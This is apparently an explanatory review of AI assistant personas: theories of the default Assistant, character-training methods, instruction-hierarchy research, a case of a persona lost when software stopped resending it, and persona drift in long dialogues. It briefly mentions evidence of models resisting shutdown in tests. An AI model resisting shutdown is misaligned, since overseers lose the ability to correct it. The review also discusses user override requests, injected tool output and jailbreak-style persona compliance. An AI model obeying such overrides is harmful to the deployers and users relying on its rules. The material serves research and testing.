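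The continuation belonged to the user, so a network that was only predicting a fair coin should have given both outcomes equal probability. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may instead have spread to the other voices the network produces. Either way, someone who assigns a persona shouldn't assume that it starts without the default assistant's preferences.

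The effect has limits. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued with lines of formatting data. A base model might well do the same. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against strong shoggoth views, because the network usually shows no sign of pursuing the Assistant's goals outside a chat.

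### A role with most of the script missing

nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, emphasises how little of the assistant's character anyone wrote down. When developers first asked networks to predict the words of a helpful AI assistant, the training data contained no real assistants of that kind. The instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless left most of the character open, and the network had to fill in the rest. Later networks could fill it in from text about earlier chatbots, along with science fiction and researchers' warnings about dangerous AI.

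This is compatible with persona selection, but it leads a user to expect different things. The assistant should be dependable on traits its developers specified and trained, such as politeness, and much less dependable where they specified nothing. If a user asks what it enjoys or how it feels about its training, the answer probably draws heavily on what people have written about chatbots. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist proposed that developers write a fuller character and be honest with it, for example by making it aware that it is a persona running on a language model and that people created it for particular purposes.

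The commenter evhub objected under *the void* that post-training is far too powerful for these influences to matter much. He imagined a good and a bad character, and guessed that more writing about AI risk might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits. Two bits would multiply the bad character's odds by four. If post-training then shifted the odds 20 bits toward the good character (an invented figure), it would multiply that character's odds by about a million. Starting from even odds, the good character would end up ahead by about 260,000 to 1.

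Another commenter replied that several characters could give the same good answers throughout training. In that case, training provides no evidence for one over another. If earlier text made one character four times as likely as another, it would still be four times as likely after training, and the characters would behave differently only in situations that training hadn't covered.

An experiment by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, supports the reply. Adding more descriptions of malign AI behaviour to the pre-training data made the assistant more malign after post-training, and adding benign descriptions made it more benign. So post-training didn't erase the influence of earlier text, although far more post-training might erase more of it.

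Another objection is that some assistants' characters are now specified in much more detail. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude using a long written description of its character, which should leave fewer gaps. But the same commenter who raised this objection doubted that the character a model absorbs is just the one its developers described. An assistant says it wouldn't resist being shut down when asked, yet there is evidence of models resisting in tests.

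In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) replies to nostalgebraist that people also speak as different characters, as when they improvise on stage or talk differently in different company. This is true, but a person's characters all share a body, whose needs persist after the conversation ends. A language model has no obvious equivalent, so its character depends more on training and context.

### Playing the assistant or being it

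David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, thinks "role-play" is the wrong word for what a trained assistant does. He wrote in a Twitter debate, quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." To realize something here means to make it actually exist. For example, a phone running a calculator program really is a calculator, whereas an actor playing a surgeon need not be one.

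Chalmers (2025) argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not the belief is real. For example, if an assistant gives 30 days as the returns period however a customer asks, and uses that figure to work out deadlines, it has a quasi-belief about the period, which may be wrong.

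Chalmers thinks this quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not the trained network or any particular computer. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which may run on machines in several countries but is still a real cart that keeps its contents. Similarly, different computers can produce successive replies in one conversation while the user is still talking to the same interlocutor. A new conversation without the old one's memory would have a new interlocutor, even if it had the same name and manner, so a customer should not expect it to know about a promise made in the old conversation.

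Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection post, questioned the distinction between realising and playing. Suppose a transcript labels the speaker as John F. Kennedy, and the network has him say that he was born in 1917. It would be odd to say that the network realises Kennedy, so Chalmers needs to explain why the Assistant is different. Lindsey suggested two possible answers. One is that post-training changed the Assistant's status, though he thinks a lot of evidence challenges this. The other is that Kennedy existed outside the network, whereas the Assistant has only ever been the network's construction.

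*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* offers another answer, based on what happens when a character acts. A simulated Kennedy can't telephone his wife or sign a cheque as the real one could, and it can write in every common programming language, which is hard to reconcile with being a president from the 1960s. A character that takes itself to be an AI assistant expects users, program output and memory files, and usually finds them. Training in which the network acts and receives the results should therefore favour the assistant as a description of the system. On this view, an assistant's idea of itself should be most accurate where training has tested it, as with the tools it can use, and arbitrary where developers simply chose a detail, such as its name.

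A reader commenting on the essay points out that the network and the character needn't have the same information. A network could represent that it is a language model tuned towards a persona while still writing lines for a Kennedy who doesn't know this. The success of the assistant role would then show that the description is accurate, but not that the network identifies with it.

Some philosophers go further than Chalmers and say that assistants have beliefs and desires, not just quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires are part of the best explanation of its behaviour. They compare this to geologists accepting tectonic plates as real because the plates are part of the best theory of the evidence. If an assistant turns down harmful requests in thousands of differently worded conversations, the best explanation may be that it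 desires to avoid harm.

One objection to interpretationism is that assistants contradict themselves and can change an answer when a question is reworded. Interpretationists can answer that people are inconsistent too, and that an assistant needs only a large enough core of consistent behaviour. That is reasonable for traits that hold up across many prompts, but it doesn't justify attributing a belief to an assistant on the basis of a single reply.

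Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and largely avoids the question of experience. The objection is fair if the aim is to find out whether the interlocutor has experiences, but Chalmers's narrower question is still useful for predicting whether its next reply will be consistent with its last.

### Doubts about talking of characters at all

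The journalist Benj Edwards, quoted in Willison (2025), calls a language model's output a "voice without person". Marks and colleagues could accept much of this as a description of the network, since they attribute the personality to a character. They would still say that knowing the character helps predict what the model writes next.

*Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) defends that middle position. It argues that realists, who think the network has the persona's mental states, can't explain how training would produce them, and that the idea of simulating a persona raises difficult conceptual questions if taken literally. It instead treats the assistant as a fictional character that the model generates, which keeps the predictive value of words like "wants" and "believes". An interpretationist would reply that no extra explanation is needed, because training produces the pattern of behaviour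 and having a belief requires nothing more. The two sides disagree largely about what a belief is, so better transcripts won't resolve the dispute.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning and that users understand them by joining in a game of make-believe. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments to explain how users can still learn facts from them. People can learn the temperature from an accurate thermometer even though it doesn't assert anything. A user who thinks of an assistant this way will ask how often its answers on a subject have been right, rather than treat a sincere tone as evidence.

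Other critics think that describing the assistant as a character explains too little. When someone asks for a restaurant in San Francisco's Mission district, the network may use what it has stored about restaurants there without working out what a helpful assistant would say. The internal evidence suggests that networks represent the assistant's traits and that changing those representations changes its behaviour, but this doesn't mean that they affect every answer. A wrong address is more likely to come from faulty information about restaurants than from the assistant's personality.

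Reasoning about the Assistant in human terms also risks encouraging people to see a human being in the software. Marks and colleagues recommend such reasoning, and even advise developers generally to treat the Assistant as if it had moral status, partly because the network might otherwise portray it as resentful. They distinguish the character from the network, but a user in a long and friendly conversation may not. Their account also gives a reason for caution, since it predicts human-sounding claims about bodies and feelings whether or not the Assistant has them.

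### Observations that would separate the views

A tester could check whether the assistant's traits stay the same across contexts by looking for the same preference in a chat, in a story and while the model speaks as someone else. If the preference appears everywhere, as in the coin-flip experiment, it probably isn't confined to what the model writes as the Assistant. Stability is weak evidence when the training data already contains the answer, because a simulated Kennedy will also give 1917 as his birth year every time. The test works better on details that neither the developers nor well-known texts have specified. On nostalgebraist's account, answers about those details should vary, while a system with settled preferences should keep giving the same answer.

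Resistance to challenge could help distinguish playing a role from having an accurate self-model. A tester could confront both the Assistant and a simulated Kennedy with evidence about what the system can do, such as its fluency in Python. If the two are equivalent roles, equally well-trained versions should resist about equally well. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* predicts that Kennedy would be easier to dislodge. In its proposed experiment, a model is told that it is Kennedy and then trained on many coding tasks. The paper predicts that it would be hard to produce a model this way that still believed it was a president in the 1960s. The experiment is only a proposal, and it would need a fair comparison, because an assistant trained to insist it is an AI may resist for that reason alone.

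Changes inside the network are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was an engineer and asked whether it was a large language model. It answered that it was both. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant persona, it denied being a language model. The answer therefore depends on an internal state that researchers can alter, as persona selection predicts. But *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues that a man who came to believe he was Jesus would probably use much the same brain machinery as before. Shared machinery therefore doesn't prove that two identities are equivalent.

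Finding out what post-training adds would be more informative. Minder and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, found that under 1% of the components they examined were specific to the post-trained model. Many of these relate to things like refusals and questions about the model's emotions. A small share could still matter a great deal if it controlled the system's goals. Researchers could suppress the inherited character components and see whether the assistant still pursued the same goals. If it did, something outside the character would probably be driving them. They could also ask the model to predict its own behaviour, first as the Assistant and then as Kennedy, and compare each prediction with what it then does. If the self-modelling view is right, the Assistant's predictions should be more accurate.

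## Giving a model a character and keeping it attached

Sturgeon and colleagues tried four ways to make a model speak as a historical figure instead of the default assistant: a description in the system prompt, example exchanges in the context, fine-tuning on in-character answers, and a longer procedure called character training. Only the last two change the model's weights. Separate tests are needed to tell whether they also change what the model treats as true.

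### Describing the character

A deployer can give a model a character by describing it in a system prompt, which is sent before the conversation. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a project that gives its users digital twins, uses this method because it needs no training and can create a persona immediately. The drawback is that the model has to process the description again on every turn. Deleting the description removes the persona, although any replies already written in character remain in the conversation as evidence for it.

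The usual failures are drifting away from the persona, contradicting earlier statements, and dropping the role. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built tests from real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat. They report that models often fail to apply relevant rules in the prompt or to resolve conflicts between the prompt and the user.

Sturgeon and colleagues' persona prompts gave the character's identity, era, communication style and limits of knowledge. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) points out a common gap in such material, which tends to record what a person knows and leave out how the person behaves in different situations. A deployed persona also needs a rule for when the role and the task conflict. A prompt for an invented receptionist at a vet's practice might therefore contain:

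- **Identity:** You are Nell, the receptionist at a small-town veterinary practice.
- **Manner:** You are kind and use short sentences. When a caller panics, you slow down and ask one question at a time.
- **Limits of knowledge:** You know the opening hours, the price list and the appointment book. You can't diagnose animals, and you have no record of earlier calls.
- **Conflicts:** If a caller describes an emergency, give the emergency number at once, even if it interrupts the conversation. If someone sincerely asks whether you are a person, say that you are an AI system.

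Without the limits, Nell would probably answer from everything the network has stored about veterinary medicine, just as a simulated Darwin might explain DNA. If there were no rule about conflicts, the outcome would depend on which continuation was more probable, and might differ from one call to the next.

### Showing the character

A deployer can show the model how the character talks by writing several questions with in-character answers and placing them before the real conversation, as Sturgeon and colleagues did with their biographical facts. This also needs no training, and the deployer can read and edit every example. But examples take up more of the context than a description of the same trait.

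Anything the examples have in common is evidence about the character, so if every sample answer is two sentences long, the model may keep to two sentences even when a caller needs detailed directions. If every sample caller is polite, the examples don't show how Nell treats an angry one. If the examples are ordinary conversation turns, software that discards the oldest turns to save space will discard them first. A deployer can avoid this by putting them in the system prompt with the description.

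### Fine-tuning on the character's answers

Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model for each persona on 300 in-character questions and answers, going through the set three times. They used LoRA, which freezes the network's existing weights (the numbers that training has set) and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the network's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W + (α/r)BA

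where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α controls the size of the correction. They set r to 64 and α to 128. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, B and A would together contain about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The correction can stay in a separate file, and removing it gives back the original model exactly.

*PersonaArena* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 1,228 examples, each consisting of a prompt and the main character's response at one step of a simulated scene. This raised three of the benchmark's scores by between 28% and 32% in scenarios the model hadn't seen. A further round of training then used 665 pairs of better and worse responses.

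*AI YOU Town* lists the drawbacks of fine-tuning as the cost of computation, poor transfer from one persona to another, and possible damage to the model's general abilities. Correcting a fine-tuned character is also slower, because fixing a wrong opening time in the training answers may require another training run rather than a minute's edit to a system prompt. It therefore makes sense to train only what should stay the same, such as manner, and to put changeable facts in the context. Fine-tuning can also be combined with a description of the persona, as when Sturgeon and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with a persona system prompt.

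### Open Character Training, step by step

AI companies use character training to shape the default assistant, but they haven't published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a complete version that others can run. They used it to train three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to have 11 personas each, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

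The procedure starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. In one statement, the humorous persona describes itself as comfortable acknowledging its own imperfections with humor. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) similarly recommends statements about who the model is, such as "I am risk-averse", over rules of the form "Whenever X, I do Y". Its explanation, based on persona selection, is that a statement about character is evidence about the speaker in every situation, while a rule covers only the situation it names.

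The next stage trains the model to prefer in-character replies. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. Each prompt therefore yields a wanted reply and an unwanted one, which the researchers use for direct preference optimisation (DPO). In its basic form, DPO adjusts the network to reduce this quantity for each pair:

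loss = −ln σ(β(Δ₁ − Δ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Δ₁ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the wanted reply compared with the starting model, and Δ₂ is the same for the unwanted reply. Before training both are 0, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training raises the wanted reply's log-probability by 10 and lowers the unwanted reply's by 10, then σ(0.1 × 20) is about 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. They also added one term to the loss that penalizes moving far from the starting model, and another that directly rewards the wanted replies.

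In the last stage, the model writes its own training material. It answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, for example by writing a long encyclopedia-style biography. In one biography, Llama, trained to be nonchalant, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also writes both sides of 2,000 ten-turn conversations, using the same persona for each side. The researchers then fine-tune it on all 12,000 transcripts. Because the transcripts contain details that nobody wrote into the constitution, the character becomes fuller, but the developer has chosen a smaller share of it.

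To test whether the characters would hold, the researchers took 500 prompts and added instructions telling the model to forget any role-play and answer as its real self. A separate classifier then tried to identify the persona from the reply. Personas set by a system prompt broke easily, and the model often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations, held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Fully trained characters held up best on average.

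They also tested recovery from an out-of-character reply. The original model wrote the first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. Models with only the preference training had classifier F1 scores of 0.79 (Llama), 0.66 (Qwen) and 0.84 (Gemma), where 1 is perfect. Further training on the self-written material raised these to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. This is good evidence that the last stage is useful, since real conversations will contain some out-of-character replies.

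An LLM judge found the trained models' replies more coherent than those of prompted models in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the target replies, so it may have favoured text that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity and suggest using human raters and other judges.

They also conclude that training had little or no effect on general ability, apart from the malicious persona, but their own table shows a drop on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with the loving one. Both drops are several times the standard error of 1.2 points. Its score on a common-sense test rose by about ten points, so the training didn't make it worse at everything. Someone who trains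 a model to have a kind persona should still measure the model's accuracy afterwards.

Each persona needs its own constitution and training run, and all of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* found that a Gemma model improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of training text, so a developer who runs a small trial may wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work. The researchers released their corrections as separate files, so the developer can reverse the change but the user can't. Resistance to "be your real self" is a strength in a branded assistant, but when a model plays a cruel ex-husband for drama practice, a distressed user needs those words to make it drop the character.

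### Checking that the model has taken the part

A deployer can check whether the model has adopted a persona by asking identity questions with known answers. Nell should give her name and workplace, quote the right price for a vaccination, decline to say why a dog is limping, and say that she is an AI system when someone sincerely asks. Each question should be worded the same way every time and asked in a fresh copy of the conversation, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. The deployer should also ask the model the same questions without the persona, because if the default assistant also declines to diagnose the dog, Nell's refusal isn't evidence that the model adopted the persona.

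A model can answer many fixed questions correctly by copying a line from its prompt, but open questions make copying harder. The tester might complain about a twenty-minute wait or ask what the worst part of the job is, then have a judge decide which of several characters the reply fits best. The judge shouldn't be told which version of the model wrote the reply. Maiya and colleagues' classifier worked in much the same way, choosing among their 11 personas.

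They also devised a test that avoids asking the model about itself, because earlier studies had found only a weak link between models' self-reports and the personality people perceive in them. They told each model to choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and adopt it without saying which. A judge inferred the choice from the model's reply to an ordinary request. From 25,000 such replies, covering about 150 traits, they calculated how strongly the model preferred each trait. Training on the loving constitution made the three models' preferences more similar, raising the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

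### When the user asks for someone else

Suppose a caller tells Nell that she is now a gardening expert. The chat template marks which text came from the deployer and which from the user, but this affects the outcome only if the model has been trained to treat them differently.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above text returned by tools such as web search. To teach it to follow compatible instructions, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed. In one example, a user can ask a car-sales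 bot to speak Spanish but can't turn it into a gardening helper. The trained model resisted attacks much better, though it sometimes refused harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact version of the rule that OpenAI now uses, with developer messages ranked between system and user messages. Start with the set of all possible replies and go through the messages from the highest rank to the lowest. If Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of replies still allowed and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the next message, then:

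- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none is

When a prompt casts a model as Nell, a receptionist, the model should honour requests that Nell could fulfil while staying in character. It should switch to Spanish if asked, since Nell can reply in Spanish, but ignore a request to become a gardening expert who isn't Nell. This rule doesn't settle requests that the prompt didn't anticipate. If a caller asks Nell how to prune roses, the right response depends on whether "receptionist" rules out giving gardening tips, which the prompt's author may never have considered.

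Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts that a second model kept making harder, and had a short program score each reply. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. But the trained model's chat replies lost slightly more often to an older model's, and its score for a style that users like fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

### How far the ranking holds

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 by putting one formatting rule in the system message and a contradictory one in the user message. For example, one rule required at least ten sentences and the other required fewer than five. When given only one rule, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system message only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model, and rarely mentioned the contradiction.

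Newer models do much better on average. In *IH-Benchmark*, a study for the security company HiddenLayer, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system message in 84.6% of conflicts with the user. GPT 5.4 reached 98.3%, while Qwen 3 235B managed 60.4%. Rules about permitted topics and attitudes, probably the study's closest category to a persona, held 93.8% of the time. The models resisted conflicting instructions in a tool's output in only 69.6% of cases, so a web page might make a model drop a character that it had maintained against users' instructions.

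Scores like these don't show whether the system message has any authority of its own. A model might follow the deployer's rule because it came first, or because it tends to follow that rule wherever it appears. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each conflict with a version that had both rules in the user message. Moving a rule to the system message raised its chance of winning by 0.45 in Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 0.29 in Llama-3.1-8B. It made almost no difference in Gemma-3-27B, whose chat template has no separate place for system text, so a deployer's system prompt becomes the start of the user's message.

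Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these influences further by sending identical text in different places and under different labels to 14 open-weight models. Every Qwen model they tried usually followed later lines over a conflicting policy sent first in the system message. When OpenAI's gpt-oss models acted on either instruction, they followed the policy more often. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the policy less often in the system message than in a labelled user message in the same position, with or without reasoning before the answer.

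Wording helps, at least in some models. McCauley and colleagues found that adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. It would be easy to add a clause telling Nell to remain Nell when a caller asks for someone else. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an older benchmark in which stating in the prompt which instructions take priority did little good. Protecting a particular rule may work better than stating a general ranking, although the two findings also come from different generations of models.

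These percentages don't measure how often users will break a character. Most of the tests involved formatting, topics or tool use in a single exchange, and Geng and colleagues say they didn't test role-playing settings. Each reply written in character also reinforces a persona, support that a formatting rule at the start of a conversation lacks. A deployer should run the "you are now someone else" test on the actual model and prompt.

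### The agent that stopped being Paul

All of this assumes that the persona text reaches the model. The software has to resend it in the system prompt on every turn, which is called anchoring. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes what happened when a program stopped resending the text.

Paul was a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on the chat service Discord. Between conversations, the software sent it scheduled messages called heartbeats, which prompted it to check whether anything needed attention. If nothing did, it replied with a fixed code. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent referred to Paul as somebody else and said it had no direct access to Discord. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent went back to talking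 as Paul.

Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had gradually displaced the persona. He recreated the conversation with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, and also replayed the original messages word for word. None of the 46 tests produced a failure, so repetition alone could not have been the cause.

He found the explanation in the harness, the software that assembles the model's context and delivers its messages. The harness added the persona text when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a log of what it sent to the model, the system prompt was 44,654 characters long on the first turn and 27,478 on the second. The missing 17,176 characters contained the persona, the heartbeat instructions and information about the Discord channel. The 21-message conversation history was intact.

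Fraile Navarro then ran the main experiment with the same model. Some sessions received the persona text only on the first turn, as in the incident, while others received it on every turn. After 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, he sent each session the original greeting. He counted a failure if the reply contained the heartbeat code, failed to recognise the Discord channel, or treated Paul as someone else. Failures occurred in 37 of the 40 sessions that received the persona text only on the first turn, and in none of the 20 that received it on every turn.

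More heartbeats didn't make failure more likely. All ten unanchored sessions failed after one heartbeat, and seven of ten failed after seven. But the form of the failure changed. After one heartbeat, half of the sessions answered the greeting with only the code. After 15, none did, and the agents instead explained in full sentences that the message was meant for Paul.

Removing the persona text did not always cause a visible failure either. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a human exchange rich in details about Paul, then resumed the session without the persona text. The model did not treat Paul as someone else in any of the 20 sessions. The history was apparently enough to sustain the character for at least one turn. Unlike the human exchange, the heartbeat exchange was automated and contained little about Paul, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

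Restoring the persona text prevented the failure in 10 of 10 sessions. It also did so in another 10 of 10 when the restored prompt left out the line naming Discord as the channel, so the agents didn't need that line to behave normally. In five other conversations, the agent referred to Paul as someone else on a turn without the persona text, then spoke as Paul on the next turn, when the text was back.

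### A persona in the record and a persona that speaks

Persuading the agent was much less reliable. When Fraile Navarro sent the user's original correction to the 37 failed sessions, only 13 returned to ordinary conversation. Several agents mistook the correction for part of someone else's conversation and sent the heartbeat code again.

He asked the apparently recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?" to see whether they were Paul again. Across two rounds, the persona was speaking in 1 of 18 recovered sessions, compared with 17 of 17 anchored ones. Most of the recovered agents said they were Claude. In another experiment, he removed Paul's name from the greeting. None of the ten unanchored agents then showed confusion about identity, but all ten said they were Claude when asked. The name in the original greeting had revealed a change that had already happened.

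Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes between represented and enacted identity. A persona is represented if the context contains information about it, and enacted if "I" in the model's replies refers to it. After the anchor was gone, the history still represented Paul, but the agent usually spoke as Claude, its default assistant, which is the kind of persona that Lu and colleagues located inside other models.

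The count of 1 against 17 depends on how one classifies the replies. No anchored agent said only that it was Paul. A typical reply was "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood", which names both the persona and the model. Under the original scoring rules, one coder counted 6 of the 17 anchored replies as Paul and another counted all 17. After seeing this disagreement, Fraile Navarro wrote new rules that distinguished the identity speaking as "I" from one used only as a label or description. Three LLM coders using these rules agreed on every reply. Writing the rules after the fact weakens the exact figures, but the anchored and recovered groups also differed clearly under the original rules, whichever coder applied them.

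The opposite caution applies to the 20 sessions that survived on human conversation. Fraile Navarro added the identity question only in a later experiment, so these sessions show that nothing went visibly wrong. Given the other results, that doesn't establish that Paul was still speaking.

The study covers one model family and one kind of software, and it ran the heartbeats over a short time instead of over days. Another model might keep a persona for more or less time without the anchor. Users of several agent programs have also reported losing custom system prompts when they resume a session. OpenClaw, the software behind Paul, now sends the persona on every turn by default and keeps the old behaviour as an option. Answers to "who am I talking to?" measure only how the model presents itself, not whether anyone is having an experience.

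### A check before deployment

An agent can chat normally after losing its persona, so reading transcripts isn't enough to detect the loss. The deployer should record the exact text sent to the model and confirm that it contains the full persona on the first and second turns, after a restart, after a scheduled job, and after the software has shortened the history. A simple text comparison will do, and it would have caught Paul's missing 17,176 characters immediately. Repeating parts of the persona later in the conversation doesn't replace this check.

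At each of those points, the tester should copy the session and ask the copy "who am I talking to right now?", without naming the persona. Using a copy keeps the question out of the real conversation. The scorer should decide in advance which answers are correct. For Nell, "I'm Nell, the practice's AI receptionist" is correct, while "I'm Claude, and Nell is the name of this service" would show that the model has reverted to the default assistant. The tester should then ask an open-ended question, since a model could give the right name and still have lost the character's manner and limits.

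The tester should also remove the persona text and run the same questions. If the answers don't change, either the questions can't detect the loss or something else, such as the history, is maintaining the persona for the moment. Repeating the test after a heartbeat or another impersonal exchange would help tell these apart.

A few runs without failures are weak evidence that the failure rate is low. With no failures in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, the type Fraile Navarro used, is about 3.84/(n + 3.84). Twenty clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%, and lowering that limit to 5% takes 73.

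The tester needs to see the replies as the model wrote them. Paul's delivery software removed heartbeat codes before showing a message to the user and dropped any reply that contained nothing else. Of the 37 failed replies in the main experiment, it would have silently discarded 9 and removed the code that revealed the failure from 19 more.

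## Measuring how far a character drifts in long conversations

Researchers use "persona drift" to describe two different changes. An assigned persona can fade into the default assistant. For example, a model playing Nell, a vet's receptionist, might start the day speaking in short, kind sentences and end it writing bulleted lists, as the default assistant would. The default assistant can also drift without an assigned persona. After an afternoon of debugging, a coding assistant that normally says it has no favourite programming language might say it loves Python.

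A test built for one of these kinds of drift can miss the other, and the remedies can conflict. Pushing a model back towards the default assistant would correct the coding assistant but erase what remains of Nell's character.

### A hundred rounds as a vampire

*Persistent Personas?*, released in December 2025, measured how assigned personas fade. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including Lestat, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and the sitcom manager Michael Scott. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. Newer models may do better. Each dialogue ran for 102 rounds of one user message and one reply, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs. Unlike in Paul's case, the persona text stayed in the system message throughout, so any fading happened while the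 model still had its persona instructions.

The researchers used two kinds of dialogue. In interviews, they asked the character about itself, such as where it grew up or what its favourite book was. In task dialogues, they gave it requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or help with a four-day trip to Lyon. As a baseline, they also ran both kinds of dialogue without assigning the models a persona.

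The researchers cut each finished dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no rounds to the full 102, and placed each of these openings before every test question, because generating a new hundred-round dialogue for each question would have been impractical. No answer therefore became part of the history for a later question. The questions tested personality, knowledge of the character's life, general tasks, adherence to exact formatting rules, and willingness to answer harmful requests. An LLM judge also rated the replies within the dialogues from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character.

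All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on. In the task dialogues they were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered, while in the interviews the drop became significant only in the last rounds. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' account of accumulating evidence. A story about a childhood in France is evidence for Lestat, while a shortbread recipe is mostly what the default assistant would have written, even if it includes a few vampire references.

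As the dialogues grew longer, the characters became more like the default assistant, which is a more predictable failure than becoming erratic. The researchers asked each model 44 open-ended questions, scored the answers on five standard personality traits, and compared the scores with the character's known profile and with the same model's profile when it had no persona. Over the course of the dialogues, the scores moved away from the character's profile and towards that of the model without a persona. The wording changed in the same direction. At the start, a search for sets of words that distinguished the persona's replies from those of the model without one found examples such as "Gaston" and "fights" for the persona and "As an AI" for the model without one. After the full dialogues, the same search found 41% fewer of these sets.

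Answers to questions about the character's own past and expertise also got worse, and here interviews gave no significant advantage over task dialogues. A long interview may keep Lestat sounding like himself throughout, but his answers about specific events in his life may still get worse.

### Why a fading character can look like an improvement

At the start of a dialogue, the models did worse on general tasks with a persona than without one. This difference gradually disappeared over the interviews. In the task dialogues, quality rose at first and then fell in the later rounds. It also fell without a persona, so a long run of unrelated requests seems to do some harm by itself. IFBench uses a program to check whether a reply obeys a rule, such as using four different coordinating conjunctions. On this test, the models with personas were less accurate than the baseline in most rounds, and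 their accuracy showed little significant change over time.

A deployer who tracked only how well Nell handled requests might therefore see improvement even as the persona faded. In the paper's example, a tutor who is supposed to teach by asking questions may begin to give answers once the persona fades, which can ruin the lesson even if every answer is correct.

Refusals also changed over the conversations. In the first round, the characters were more likely than the baseline both to answer harmful questions and to refuse harmless ones. As the dialogues went on, refusals of harmful questions rose in both interviews and task dialogues, while refusals of harmless questions rose in the interviews and fell in the task dialogues. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first described how to cause someone pain, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. Playing the witch Mary Sibley, the same model first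 helped with staging a massacre for a television show, then refused after the interview, even though the request was for fiction. A safety test of a persona should therefore include the first round, when these characters complied most readily, and a fidelity test should include late rounds.

### How much the figures can bear

Every dialogue fit in the model's context window, so overflow doesn't explain the forgotten characters. Nemotron 49B came closest to its limit, with a longest dialogue of 96,000 tokens out of a possible 131,000, while Gemini used 87,000 out of a million. The models may still have made poor use of such long texts, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the task dialogues did more damage than the interviews even when the researchers compared them at equal numbers of tokens.

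Larger models lost less of the character than smaller ones in the same family, though the loss remained significant in the largest models tested.

The evidence is stronger for some of these results than for others, because the judge was better at some jobs. One of the researchers scored 250 samples by hand and compared the scores using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

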